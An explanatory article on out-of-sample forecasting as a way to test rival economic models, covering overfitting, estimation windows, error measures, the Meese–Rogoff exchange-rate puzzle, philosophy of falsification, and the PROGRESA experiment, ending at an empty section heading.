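# Out-of-sample forecasting as a test between rival economic models

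## Testing an economic model on data it has not seen

Out-of-sample forecasting tests an economic model on data that played no role in fitting or choosing it. An economist fits the model to one part of the historical record, uses it to predict another part, and measures how far the predictions miss. To test rival models against each other, the economist uses each to forecast the same data and compares their errors.

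Out-of-sample forecasts are useful to economists, who usually have several models of the same thing. In *Econometrics*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, Ouliaris observes that competing models often explain the same recurring relationship, and that few of them give a useful clue to the size of the effect. The models may all describe past data well enough. Economists can use new data to discard some of them, provided that all the models are given the same forecasting task, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

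### Theories, equations and estimated numbers

Ouliaris's *Economic Models* describes an economic model as a simplified picture of reality that yields testable hypotheses. Theory alone usually gives only the direction of an effect, for example that households spend more when they earn more. To get a forecast, the economist turns the theory into an equation and uses historical data to estimate its coefficients, such as the extra spending that follows an extra 100 dollars of income. In a forecasting contest, a model therefore means both the theory and the estimated equation.

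The Phillips curve, the idea that inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low, is a much-tested case. Stripped to its core, a forecasting version reads:

*inflation over the next year − inflation now = a + b × unemployment rate now + error*

The theory requires *b* to be negative, but the value of *a* and the size of *b* are estimated from data. If the estimates were *a* = 3 and *b* = −0.5, the model would predict that inflation rises by one percentage point when unemployment is 4 percent and stays the same when it is 6 percent.

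Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a model as a set of permitted prediction rules and estimation as picking the rule in that set that best fits the data. In one example, the task is to predict the sure payment that a person would accept in place of a lottery. A classic model allows only rules of the form (Σ *p z*^α)^(1/α), where the *z* are the prizes, the *p* their probabilities, and α a single number for the person's attitude to risk. With α = 0.5, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 25. A neural network with enough internal units can approximate any continuous relationship. Economists deliberately restrict the set so that they can interpret the rule that fits best.

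### Why a good fit proves little

The larger the set of permitted rules, the easier it is to find one that matches the known data. Suppose inflation over ten years was 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 percent. One forecaster uses a constant, and the best-fitting one is the average, 2.0, which misses the known data by up to 0.2 points. A second forecaster uses a polynomial of degree nine, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients, which can pass exactly through all ten points. Inflation in the eleventh year is 2.1 percent, so the constant misses by 0.1 points and the curve, which forecasts 102.1 percent, misses by 100 points.

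The forecast is absurd because the curve's value in year eleven is a weighted sum of the ten observations, with weights as large as 252 (for year six). A change of 0.1 points in that year's inflation, which could be just measurement error, moves the forecast by 25 points. Few economists would extrapolate a ninth-degree polynomial, and their forecasts usually fail less badly, but the same problem, called overfitting, is common. An overfitted rule performs well on the data at hand and poorly on new data because its coefficients reflect accidents in the original data as well as the pattern.

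A model with one or two coefficients has much less room for this, and Liang notes that out-of-sample testing is not strictly necessary there. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* objects more strongly. It is a retrospective on the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to judge whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another. It argues that the test suits the comparison of forecasts, that simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist for comparing models, and that the belief that out-of-sample analysis is good insurance against overfitting is largely false. The objection is strongest when the sample is small, since every observation held back for testing is one fewer for estimation.

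Theory-heavy models can also do badly on new data. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives its equations from the choices of households and firms, and includes random shocks. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) tests a standard DSGE model, the Smets–Wouters model, on data not used to estimate it. The model's forecasts of consumption, investment, output and wages were poor. They lagged the 2009 recession, underestimated its depth, and kept predicting a much stronger recovery than occurred, even ten years later.

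### Training sets, test sets and moving windows

The basic remedy is to split the data into a training set and a test set before fitting any model. The economist estimates the model on the training set and scores it on the test set with a loss function, which turns each forecast error into a penalty. Cross-validation repeats this so that each part of the data is used in turn as the test set.

The test set must not be used to estimate a model's coefficients or to choose between models. Machine-learning researchers therefore often set aside another portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model, and use the test set only at the end. The Smets–Wouters study instead used the test set to select the forecasts it compared with the original model's. These forecasts came from versions of the model with the data series permuted. Their coefficients were estimated from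 the training data alone, but the twenty versions shown were those that had predicted the test data best, which the study calls a post-hoc measure. The original model still failed, but the twenty versions' lead over it is partly due to this selection.

With data ordered in time, the test normally runs forward. The forecast horizon is the distance between the last observation available to the forecaster and the period that the forecast concerns. In recursive evaluation the economist makes a forecast, moves ahead, refits the model on past data only, and forecasts again. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, set out the main ways of choosing the data for each estimate. Take 120 quarters of data, a first estimate that uses 80 of them, and a horizon of four quarters, which makes 37 forecasts in all:

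| Estimation window | Quarters used for the first forecast (of quarter 84) | For the second (of quarter 85) | For the last (of quarter 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1–80 | 1–80 | 1–80 |
| Rolling | 1–80 | 2–81 | 37–116 |
| Expanding | 1–80 | 1–81 | 1–116 |

Under the fixed scheme the coefficients never change, although the latest observations still enter the equation as inputs. (West and McCracken, like many econometricians, use "recursive" only for the expanding window.) A fixed window differs from a fixed origin, where all forecasts are made from a single date. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) recommends moving the origin as the more rigorous method, but warns that history provides only one sequence of events and that a method can overfit to the order in which they happened.

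An expanding window uses all the past data, which is an advantage as long as the economy keeps working in the same way. A rolling window drops old data that may no longer apply, but its estimates are noisier. How much the choice of window matters depends on the series. In *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019), forecasts of monthly inflation improved strongly as the rolling window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months gave the best balance between reducing noise in the estimates and adapting to gradual change in the economy. For a series of realized volatility, a measure of how much a price fluctuates, rolling windows of 250 or more observations and an expanding window all gave almost the same accuracy.

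### Real forecasts and simulated ones

An ordinary forecast is made before the event. On June 22, 2026, the New York Fed (2026), the New York branch of the US central bank, published one from its DSGE model. The forecast for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, was 3.1 percent over the four quarters to the end of 2026, with a 68 percent band from 2.5 to 3.7. In March the same model's forecast had been 2.5 percent. It rose because the bank feeds the model professional forecasters' estimates for the current quarter, which were more than a percentage point higher, at an annual rate, than the model's own. In October, *The U.S. Economy* (Athreya 2026) reported core inflation of 3.0 percent for the year to August. That is close to the forecast, but the forecast can't be checked until the fourth-quarter figures are published.

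Nobody can adjust a forecast made before the outcome is known to fit that outcome. But a forecast for the end of the year yields only one result a year, and comparing models takes dozens. Most comparisons therefore use simulated forecasts, which economists call pseudo out-of-sample. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, describe the procedure as choosing a past date, specifying and estimating the model with only the data available then, making a forecast, and repeating these steps for every date in the test period.

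An out-of-sample test can still use information that was unavailable at the time of the forecast, because statistical agencies later revise their figures. The version of a dataset available on a given date is called its vintage. Stock and Watson acknowledge that a strict simulation would use the old vintages, but they still allow final data. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (2022) compares models built on 2020-vintage data with professional forecasters who had only the data available at the time. Using the original vintages would have required estimating 4,600 models at each horizon instead of 100, and for many countries those vintages are difficult or impossible to find. The choice is understandable, but it gives the models better data than the forecasters had.

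The choice of equations also introduces hindsight. An economist who tests a model on the 1990s usually tests its latest specification, whose designers already knew what had happened in the 1990s. *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2018) accepts that simulated forecasts are therefore "not true ex ante forecasts", and treats any comparison as conditional on the theory and possibly on some parameter values. It still recommends using the latest revised data, which it considers the best estimates of what the economy did.

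Large language models are the extreme case, because their training text may contain the outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites earlier work in which such models reproduced past economic values almost verbatim, even when instructed to use only information from before a cutoff date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave models economic statistics for, say, May 2005, told them to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for an interest rate a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same statistics and cutoff, but with a date after the model's release. A model that followed the cutoff should produce the same spread of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. Simulated forecasts of past periods are therefore weak evidence of these models' forecasting ability, and the safe test is to forecast periods after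 a model's release.

### Errors, persistence and rare events

The most common score for a numerical forecast is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. If the forecasts are 2, 2 and 3 percent and the outcomes are 3, 1 and 5 percent, the errors are 1, −1 and 2 percentage points, their squares are 1, 1 and 4, and the mean squared error is 2. Because the errors are squared, the one two-point error counts twice as much as the two one-point errors combined. The square root of the mean squared error, about 1.4 here, is in percentage points, and Stock and Watson report their results in that form.

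Many economic series change slowly. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past values, measures this. Suppose unemployment over six years is 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6 percent. The average is 5, so the deviations from it are −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying each deviation by the next and adding the products gives 3. The squared deviations add up to 6, so the autocorrelation at a distance of one year is 3/6, or 0.5. A forecaster who always predicted the previous year's rate would have been right in four of the last five years, but would have missed the rise from 4 to 6 percent.

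The share of correct yes-or-no forecasts can be similarly misleading when one outcome is far rarer than the other (class imbalance). If 40 of 1,000 country-years contain a banking crisis, the forecast "never a crisis" is correct 96 percent of the time but misses every crisis. Forecasters of rare events therefore use other scores, including precision (the share of predicted events that occurred) and recall (the share of actual events that were predicted). The popular ROC-AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen event ranks above a randomly chosen non-event) is a less safe choice. *Product progression* (Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, 2023), a study of export forecasts, warns that it is strongly biased when the imbalance is large.

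### Two successes that do not compare

Suppose one paper reports that a Phillips curve forecast consumer prices with 10 percent less error than a "no change" forecast between 1984 and 1999. Another reports that a model based on interest rates forecast a different price index with 15 percent less error than a different simple forecast between 1970 and 1990. Both models may have succeeded out of sample, but these results give no reason to prefer the second. Its simple forecast may have been less accurate, and its period easier to predict.

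When Stock and Watson surveyed the literature on inflation forecasting, papers used different sample periods, inflation series and benchmarks (the simple forecasts a model must beat), and the results were "curiously dependent upon these details". In an influential 2001 study, Atkeson and Ohanian had found that from 1984 to 1999 no standard Phillips curve beat a benchmark that projected the past year's inflation forward. Later work showed that this result was very sensitive to the period and the horizon. Stock and Watson ran the same test on 192 forecasting procedures, using five measures of US inflation and data from 1953 to 2008. Phillips curves did better than forecasts from past inflation alone at some times, such as the late 1990s, and worse at others, such as the mid-1990s, so two careful researchers with different test periods could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

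Tashman also found that researchers had paid attention to how they chose series and error measures but had not formally analyzed how they ran the tests, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare. Albora and colleagues call existing methods of forecasting exports "practically impossible to compare" because there is no common framework. Data preparation can also matter a great deal. In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) ran 11 models on about 29,000 series, preparing the data in 16 ways. Choosing the preparation to suit each series improved accuracy by roughly 27 to 87 percent, depending on the model, and changed the rankings.

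Anyone who compares models this way therefore has to decide how to prepare the data, how to split them into training and test sets, which score to use, which benchmark the models must beat, and which significance test to use to distinguish a real difference in accuracy from luck.

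## When losing a forecasting contest refutes a model

Economists who agreed on all of those choices could still disagree about what a defeat means. Some would discard the losing model, while others would blame, sometimes correctly, a small sample, poor measurement or a change in the economy.

### From a failed prediction to a false theory

Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), started from the point that observations can disprove a universal claim but cannot prove it. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans people have seen. A scientific theory should therefore rule out some observations, and scientists should look for them. Economic models rarely rule out anything completely. The Phillips curve equation contains an error term, and if that term can take any value, so can next year's inflation. Popper saw the same problem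 in statements about probability, which no observation strictly contradicts. He proposed, as a convention, that scientists treat very improbable results as if the theory ruled them out, provided that they can reproduce the results.

Milton Friedman's "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) argues that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. The predictions may concern the past, as long as the forecaster does not yet know the facts. Friedman would reject a hypothesis if its predictions fail "frequently" or "more often than predictions from an alternative hypothesis". These standards can conflict, because a hypothesis may fail often and still beat every alternative, or fail rarely and lose to one that fails even less. A forecasting contest measures only how a hypothesis performs against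 the alternative.

A theory also needs help to produce a prediction. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), and W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). To forecast inflation, an economist combines the theory behind the Phillips curve (*T*) with auxiliary assumptions: the relationship is a straight line (*A*₁), the unemployment rate is a good measure of how many people want work (*A*₂), the coefficients are the same as in the training period (*A*₃), and the estimates are close to the true values (*A*₄). The prediction *P* follows from all of them together:

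*if T and A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄, then P*

If *P* is false, at least one of the five is false, but the economist cannot tell which by logic alone. Quine added that people can hold on to any statement if they revise enough of the others. Popper answered that a rescuing assumption is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable. By this rule, an economist who blames a failed forecast on an oil shock that changed the coefficients should be able to name other data in which the change should show up.

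### How a true model can lose

With squared errors, the expected penalty of a forecast has roughly three parts:

*expected squared error = noise + error from a wrong equation + error from imprecise estimates*

The noise is the same for every model. Only the error from a wrong equation bears on whether a model is true. A false rival with no parameters to estimate has no estimation error, and this can be enough for it to win the contest.

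Suppose that *y* = 0.08*x* + *e*, where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise *e* has variance 1, and the forecaster knows that the intercept is zero. The forecaster estimates the slope from 100 observations. The estimate is right on average, but its variance of about 1/100 adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. A rival forecaster wrongly assumes that the slope is zero, which adds only 0.08², or 0.0064. The true equation therefore has the higher expected squared error, 1.01 against 1.0064. Its expected error is lower only if the slope is estimated from more than about 156 observations (1/0.0064). With 100 observations, the estimated slope would forecast worse than a slope of zero in about 42 percent of training samples, even if the test set were endless and chance played no part in the scoring.

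More data solve this problem, but they do not protect a forecast from a change in the economy. Suppose a variable fluctuates around 2 with a noise variance of 1, and a model's estimate of the mean is exactly 2. After the training period the mean drops to 0, so the expected squared error of the model's forecast rises from 1 to 2² + 1 = 5. The rule "repeat the last value" contains no economics. Before the break its expected squared error was 2, higher than the model's because the rule carries the last period's noise into the forecast. In the first period after the break it rises to 6. From then on, both the last value and the outcome come from the new regime, so the rule's expected squared error returns to 2, compared with 5 for a forecast that stays at 2.

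Refitting the model helps less than one might expect. With 100 old observations and 20 new ones, an expanding window gives an estimated mean of about 1.67 and an expected squared error of 3.8. A rolling window of 20 observations would by then contain only new data, reducing the expected squared error to 1.05.

Michael Clements and David Hendry built a theory of economic forecasting around structural breaks, notably in *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999). They argued that shifts in the mean of a series are the main cause of large forecast failures, and that after such a shift a naive rule can beat a model that has the causes right. The shift contradicts the economic theory behind the model if that theory implies a constant mean. But if the mean reflected a policy that the government has since abandoned, the mistake was to assume that the policy would continue.

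Economists can judge how strongly a defeat counts against a model by estimating how often the model would lose that badly if it were true. They can simulate thousands of artificial histories from the model, run the same contest on each, and count the defeats at least as bad as the real one. If such defeats are common, the real one is little evidence against the model. If they are rare, the theory or at least one of its auxiliary assumptions is probably false.

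### Exchange rates against a random walk

The best-known defeat of this kind concerns exchange rates. The major currencies began to float in March 1973, and economists soon had models that described the movements well within the sample. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on later data. All three are special cases of one equation:

*s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅TB + a₆TB\* + u*

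Here *s* is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, *m* the logarithm of the money supply, *y* the logarithm of real income, *r* the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation, *TB* the accumulated trade balance and *u* an error. Asterisks mark the foreign country. In every version *a*₁ should equal 1, so a 10 percent increase in a country's money supply lowers the value of its currency by about 10 percent.

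The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes that prices adjust at once and that the exchange rate follows the two countries' price levels. The Dornbusch–Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. A higher American interest rate goes with a weaker dollar in the Frenkel–Bilson model and a stronger one in the Dornbusch–Frankel model. The Hooper–Morton model adds the trade balances to the Dornbusch–Frankel model.

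Meese and Rogoff used monthly data up to June 1981 for the dollar against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, and for a trade-weighted average of the dollar's exchange rates. They made their first forecasts in November 1976, for one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then moved forward month by month with an expanding window. The benchmark was a random walk, which means forecasting that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

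Meese and Rogoff also gave the economic models a large advantage. Forecasting an exchange rate a year ahead with this equation requires forecasts of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, but they used the actual future values instead. This removed one auxiliary assumption, that the inputs are predictable, so the models' errors could not be blamed on bad forecasts of the inputs.

In the main comparison, no model had a lower root mean squared error than the random walk at any horizon. The figures below, which are approximately percentages, come from a variant in which Meese and Rogoff replaced the money supplies with price levels because the demand for money had been unstable.

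| Exchange rate | Months ahead | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Dollar/mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Dollar/yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Dollar/pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
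| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The random walk forecast poorly, with a typical error of 18 percent for the yen over a year, but the economic models did no better. Purely statistical models, which extrapolate from past exchange rates or from past values of all the variables, did not beat it consistently either. Some variants of the economic models beat the random walk in some cases. For example, the Hooper–Morton model's error was 2 percentage points lower for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months when it used past inflation as the measure of expected inflation. But no variant beat the random walk across currencies and horizons.

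Meese and Rogoff claimed only that the models forecast no better than the random walk, which is plain enough when the models have the larger errors. They did not test whether the random walk was significantly better, and their conclusion did not require it. There is little evidence at long horizons, though, because the test period lasted less than five years and so holds only four twelve-month forecasts that do not overlap.

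### The search for the false assumption

Meese and Rogoff then tried to find out which part of the package had caused the failure, and their list of possible causes fits Duhem's argument. The estimates might be imprecise. The coefficients might have changed with the oil shocks or new policies. The explanatory variables might respond to the exchange rate, which would distort the estimates. Or the equation might be wrong because of its assumptions about prices, money demand, expected inflation or the returns that investors require on different currencies.

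Meese and Rogoff dealt most thoroughly with imprecise estimates, the problem with the slope of 0.08. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), they estimated only the intercept and set the slopes to a range of values from theory and from earlier research on money demand and prices. The models still lost at horizons of up to a year over a wide range of these values, so imprecise estimates can't be the main explanation. This is also evidence against distortion from variables that respond to the exchange rate, since the imposed slopes did not come from the exchange-rate data.

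The other possible causes were harder to confirm or rule out. Replacing money supplies with price levels, as in the table, did not help. Leaving out the dollar, because American money demand was especially unstable, helped with the yen against the mark, for which the Dornbusch–Frankel model had a twelve-month error of 16.0 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for the random walk. It did not help with the pound against either currency. To allow for changing coefficients, Meese and Rogoff tried giving recent data more weight only once, in a model of the exchange rate's own past. They could not identify a single dominant cause.

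The contest refuted the joint claim that one of these equations, with stable coefficients and the measures then in use, explained the movements of the major exchange rates from month to month and over a year. Economists had come to believe roughly this because the equations fit well in-sample. The contest did not show that money supplies or interest rates have no effect on exchange rates.

### When the theory itself predicts a draw

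Charles Engel and Kenneth West, in "Exchange Rates and Fundamentals" (2005), argued that the standard theory itself implies something close to a random walk. An exchange rate is the price of an asset, so it depends on what traders expect it to be worth later. In a simple version:

*exchange rate now = (1 − b) × fundamentals now + b × exchange rate expected next period*

The fundamentals are variables such as relative money supplies and incomes, and the discount factor *b* is close to 1. Applying the equation to each future rate in turn makes today's rate a weighted sum of all expected future fundamentals. Traders have already priced in whatever they can predict, so the rate changes almost entirely in response to news.

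Suppose that each quarter's growth in the fundamentals equals half of the previous quarter's growth plus an unpredictable shock. Past growth then explains 25 percent of the variance of current growth, which makes the fundamentals fairly predictable. With *b* = 0.97, the theory gives:

*change in the exchange rate = 0.029 × last quarter's growth in fundamentals + 1.94 × shock*

Past growth explains only 0.03 percent of the variance in exchange-rate changes. By the same arithmetic as for the slope of 0.08, an economist who had to estimate the 0.029 would need about 3,300 quarters of data, more than 800 years, to beat a forecast of "no change" on average. In such a world the true model would regularly lose the contest, so a loss would not be evidence against it. Engel, Mark and West (2007), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, conclude that beating a random walk is too strong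 a criterion for accepting an exchange-rate model.

Liang makes a related distinction between a model that fails to capture patterns in its inputs and inputs that have little predictive power. Liang recommends comparing a model's error with the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same inputs. In the example, that lowest error is almost the same as the random walk's, so a better equation with the same inputs would barely reduce the error.

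The argument works for true forecasts, but Meese and Rogoff had given their models the actual future values of the fundamentals. In the example, anyone who knew this quarter's fundamentals could work out the shock, and from it the exact change in the exchange rate. Rogoff (2008) makes this reply in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*. Discounting might explain why fundamentals are of so little use in predicting exchange rates, but it doesn't explain why a model would fit badly even with the realized values. The cause of that must be unstable coefficients, a wrong equation or some other problem.

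Engel and colleagues also question the test with realized values. If *s* = *x* + *u*, then *s* = ⅔*s* + ⅓(*x* + *u*) is also true. An economist who puts the realized values of *s* and *x* into the second equation gets an error only a third as large from the same theory. Rogoff replies that most studies avoid this pitfall, since few people would put the exchange rate on both sides. But a less obvious version uses the forward rate (the price agreed today for currency delivered later), which tracks the exchange rate almost one for one. With realized inputs, the contest is therefore fair only if everyone agrees beforehand which inputs a model may use.

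Rogoff also describes where the models succeed. They explain part of the movement in exchange rates over several years, and they get the direction right in the moments after a central bank announces an interest rate. They fail at horizons of one month to one year. The Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars are exceptions even there, because they move with the world prices of the commodities these countries export. On Friedman's criterion, losing the forecasting contest counts against a model meant to explain monthly changes, but much less against one meant to explain changes over a decade.

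### Claims that the models now work

Economists have repeatedly declared the puzzle solved. Two years after the original paper, Meese and Rogoff's *Was It Real?* (1985) found that the models did somewhat less badly on data from the early 1980s. Rossi's *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013) reviewed the later successes and found that they depended on the predictor, horizon, period and evaluation method. Models with few estimated coefficients did better, as one would expect if estimation noise is part of the problem. *Exchange Rate Prediction Redux* extended the comparison to models that include central banks' interest-rate rules, the yield curve, and measures of risk and liquidity, and found that a combination of model and currency that works in one period need not work in another.

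In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) make the most ambitious recent claim. They explain monthly changes in the dollar's rate against seven currencies between January 1999 and August 2023. Their equation includes real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation), inflation, the American trade balance, a measure of global risk, and a measure of how much investors will pay for the safety and liquidity of US government bonds. It accounts for 24 percent (the pound) to 38 percent (the Australian dollar) of the variance, which is a lot for monthly changes in an exchange rate. The monetary variables contribute about as much as the others. Engel and Wu treat the yen and the Swiss franc separately, on the grounds that Japan and Switzerland had long periods of deflation and intervened heavily in the currency market, and that investors use both currencies as safe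 havens.

They also estimated the equation, without the liquidity measure, on rolling 20-year windows, the first starting in 1973. In the early windows the fit is poor and some coefficients have the wrong sign. The fit then improves almost continuously. In contests modeled on Meese and Rogoff's, the equation fails in the early years but shows clear explanatory power in the later ones.

Engel and Wu attribute the change to monetary policy. Before central banks committed to controlling inflation, they often raised interest rates by less than inflation had risen. In theory, exchange rates can then move just because traders expect them to, and no model based on fundamentals will fit. Popper would accept this rescuing assumption because it has other consequences that could turn out to be wrong. Engel and Wu estimated when each country's central bank began to respond strongly enough, and found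 that the fit improved at around the same dates. They also found that currencies reacted more strongly to surprising inflation figures in the second half of the period for which they had traders' forecasts.

Their result is more modest than it may sound. The equation uses the same month's interest rates and risk measures, so, like Meese and Rogoff's, it tests explanation rather than prediction. The significance test they use adjusts for a model's estimation noise, so a model can pass even if its errors are larger than the random walk's. They also chose their variables with hindsight. They included global risk and liquidity because studies since 2000 had found that the dollar rises in times of stress.

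Meese and Rogoff's result seems to hold for actual forecasts. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) used machine-learning models with an expanding window to forecast the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, and its findings were largely consistent with theirs. The models relied mostly on the latest values and recent averages of the exchange rate, so they had more or less learned the random walk.

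### Whether to hold data back at all

Meese and Rogoff took the contrast between good in-sample fit and poor out-of-sample fit as an argument for out-of-sample testing. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian disputed this reading of such contrasts in "In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability" (2004). Economists often find that one variable predicts another in a full-sample test but not in an out-of-sample test, and conclude that the full-sample result was a fluke. Inoue and Kilian argued that the results more likely differ because full-sample tests have more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a relationship that exists.

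Splitting the data reduces the power of a test. Suppose the true slope is 0.2, *x* and the noise both have variance 1, and there are 200 observations. A test at the 5 percent level that uses all the observations detects the slope about 81 percent of the time. The same test on a held-back half detects it about 52 percent of the time.

Most economists accept this drawback in exchange for protection against data mining, which here means trying many variables and reporting the one that works. If a researcher tests 20 useless and unrelated variables at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Holding data back lowers this to 5 percent if the researcher picks the best variable on the training set and tests only that one on the test set. If the researcher tries all 20 on the test set and reports the winner, the chance is 64 percent again. Diebold's retrospective on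 the Diebold–Mariano test also objects that nothing in a simulated out-of-sample test stops a researcher from going back and trying another model. Diebold still values such tests for showing how models performed in particular historical episodes.

A full-sample test can also adjust for the search. With 20 candidates, the researcher can require significance at 0.25 percent instead of 5, which brings the chance of a false discovery back to about 5 percent. If one of the 20 variables is real and has the slope of 0.2, this stricter test detects it about 42 percent of the time. Choosing the best candidate on one half of the data and testing it on the other detects it only about 23 percent of the time, because a useless variable often fits the first half better by chance. In this comparison, Inoue and Kilian are right that holding data back is the weaker method.

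But the correction only works if the researcher knows and reports the number of attempts. *The worst of both worlds*, a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, describes how researchers choose transformations, outliers and variables after seeing how each choice affects the result, often without realizing that this is improper. Nobody can count these attempts afterwards, and it is even harder to measure the hindsight researchers gain from other economists' work on the same few decades of data. A test set taken from those decades has the same weakness.

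A researcher cannot choose a model to fit data that do not yet exist. Meese and Rogoff had less than ten years of data, and Rogoff could report 25 years later that their finding had held up as more came in, which is a good reason to take it seriously. Engel and Wu's sample ends in August 2023, so the months since then offer a similar test of their equation, as long as nobody adjusts it first.

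## Holding out a policy change or a different setting

If new months of data resemble the old ones, rival theories that disagree about how the economy works may still forecast them equally well. Economists therefore also look for test data in which something important is different, such as a new policy, another state or another group of people.

### Theories that agree until the policy changes

Suppose that inflation has long fluctuated around 2 percent, and that two economists explain unemployment differently:

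*Theory A: unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation*

*Theory B: unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)*

In theory A, higher inflation always lowers unemployment. In theory B, it does so only if people did not expect it. As long as everyone expects 2 percent inflation, theory B reduces to theory A, so the two make identical forecasts and no amount of data can distinguish them. If the central bank then raises inflation to 6 percent and keeps it there, both theories predict that unemployment will at first fall from 6 to 4 percent. Once people expect the higher inflation, theory A still predicts 4 percent unemployment, but theory B predicts a return to 6 percent.

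Robert Lucas made the general point in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). People's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so the coefficients of an equation estimated under one policy may change when the policy does. If theory B is true, theory A's constant of 7 is correct only while people expect 2 percent inflation, and an economist who relied on it would wrongly promise a lasting fall in unemployment. The Lucas critique led many economists to prefer structural models, which are based on things that a new policy should not change, such as people's preferences.

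Rival theories seldom predict exactly the same thing, but they can still be hard to tell apart. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, give the example of a model of young men's careers that was fitted to ages 16 to 26 and tested on later ages. Careers follow a strong trend with age and the model builds in that trend, so its forecasts for later ages may not clearly distinguish it from other models.

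Forecasting the response to a policy change is a harder test. In 1982 one American firm, whose pension plan had encouraged workers to stay until 55, offered those over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) fitted models to data from before the offer, and their structural model forecast the response better than a purely statistical one. But such changes are rare, and other things may have changed between the periods before and after the policy. A randomized experiment avoids the second problem because it compares people with and without the new policy over the same period.

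### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997 Mexico introduced PROGRESA, a program that paid poor families if their children attended school on at least 85 percent of days. For the evaluation, 320 randomly chosen villages joined the program and 186 served as controls. Payments in the program villages began in the fall of 1998. Together with some money for food and health, they averaged 55 dollars a month, about a quarter of an average family's income.

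Todd and Wolpin (*American Economic Review*, 2006) fitted a structural model to the control families and to the other families before the payments began, so no family in the data had yet received a subsidy. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home, taking into account how these choices affect later years.

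School was free, so the data did not show how families respond to its price. But a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and children's wages varied, partly with the distance to the nearest city. Todd and Wolpin used this variation to estimate how much income parents would give up for schooling. They could then add the subsidy to the model as income a family receives only if the child attends.

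The model forecast school attendance among subsidized children aged 12 to 15 to within one percentage point of the actual rate, which was about 75 percent for girls and slightly higher for boys. Most of these children would have attended anyway, so the rate was fairly easy to predict. The effect of the subsidy is harder to predict. The model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points for girls in the subsidized villages. The measured effect was 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on whether one compares the two groups of villages, compares the subsidized villages before and after, or combines both comparisons. The model did worse for boys. It predicted about the same effect as for girls, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero.

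The close match for girls makes the evidence look more precise than it is. Only about 220 girls of this age were subsidized, so chance alone could easily have moved their attendance rate by six points either way. The experiment could reveal a badly wrong model, but not one that predicted an effect of 6 points instead of 10.

The forecast also depended on auxiliary assumptions, including that a peso of subsidy affects parents' decisions just as a peso of the child's wages does. Economists who also fit their model to subsidized families can let the two effects differ, but then they can't use those families to test it. Another assumption was that the control families did not expect to join the program later. Todd and Wolpin checked this by comparing the model's fit before and after the program started, and found it about equally good.

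A model that passes such a test can help estimate the effects of policies that no experiment has tried. Todd and Wolpin estimated that the program could increase its gain in average schooling by about a quarter, at the same cost, by paying nothing before sixth grade and 43 percent more from then on. The experiment supports this estimate only indirectly, because it tested just one payment schedule.

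### Texas as the test set

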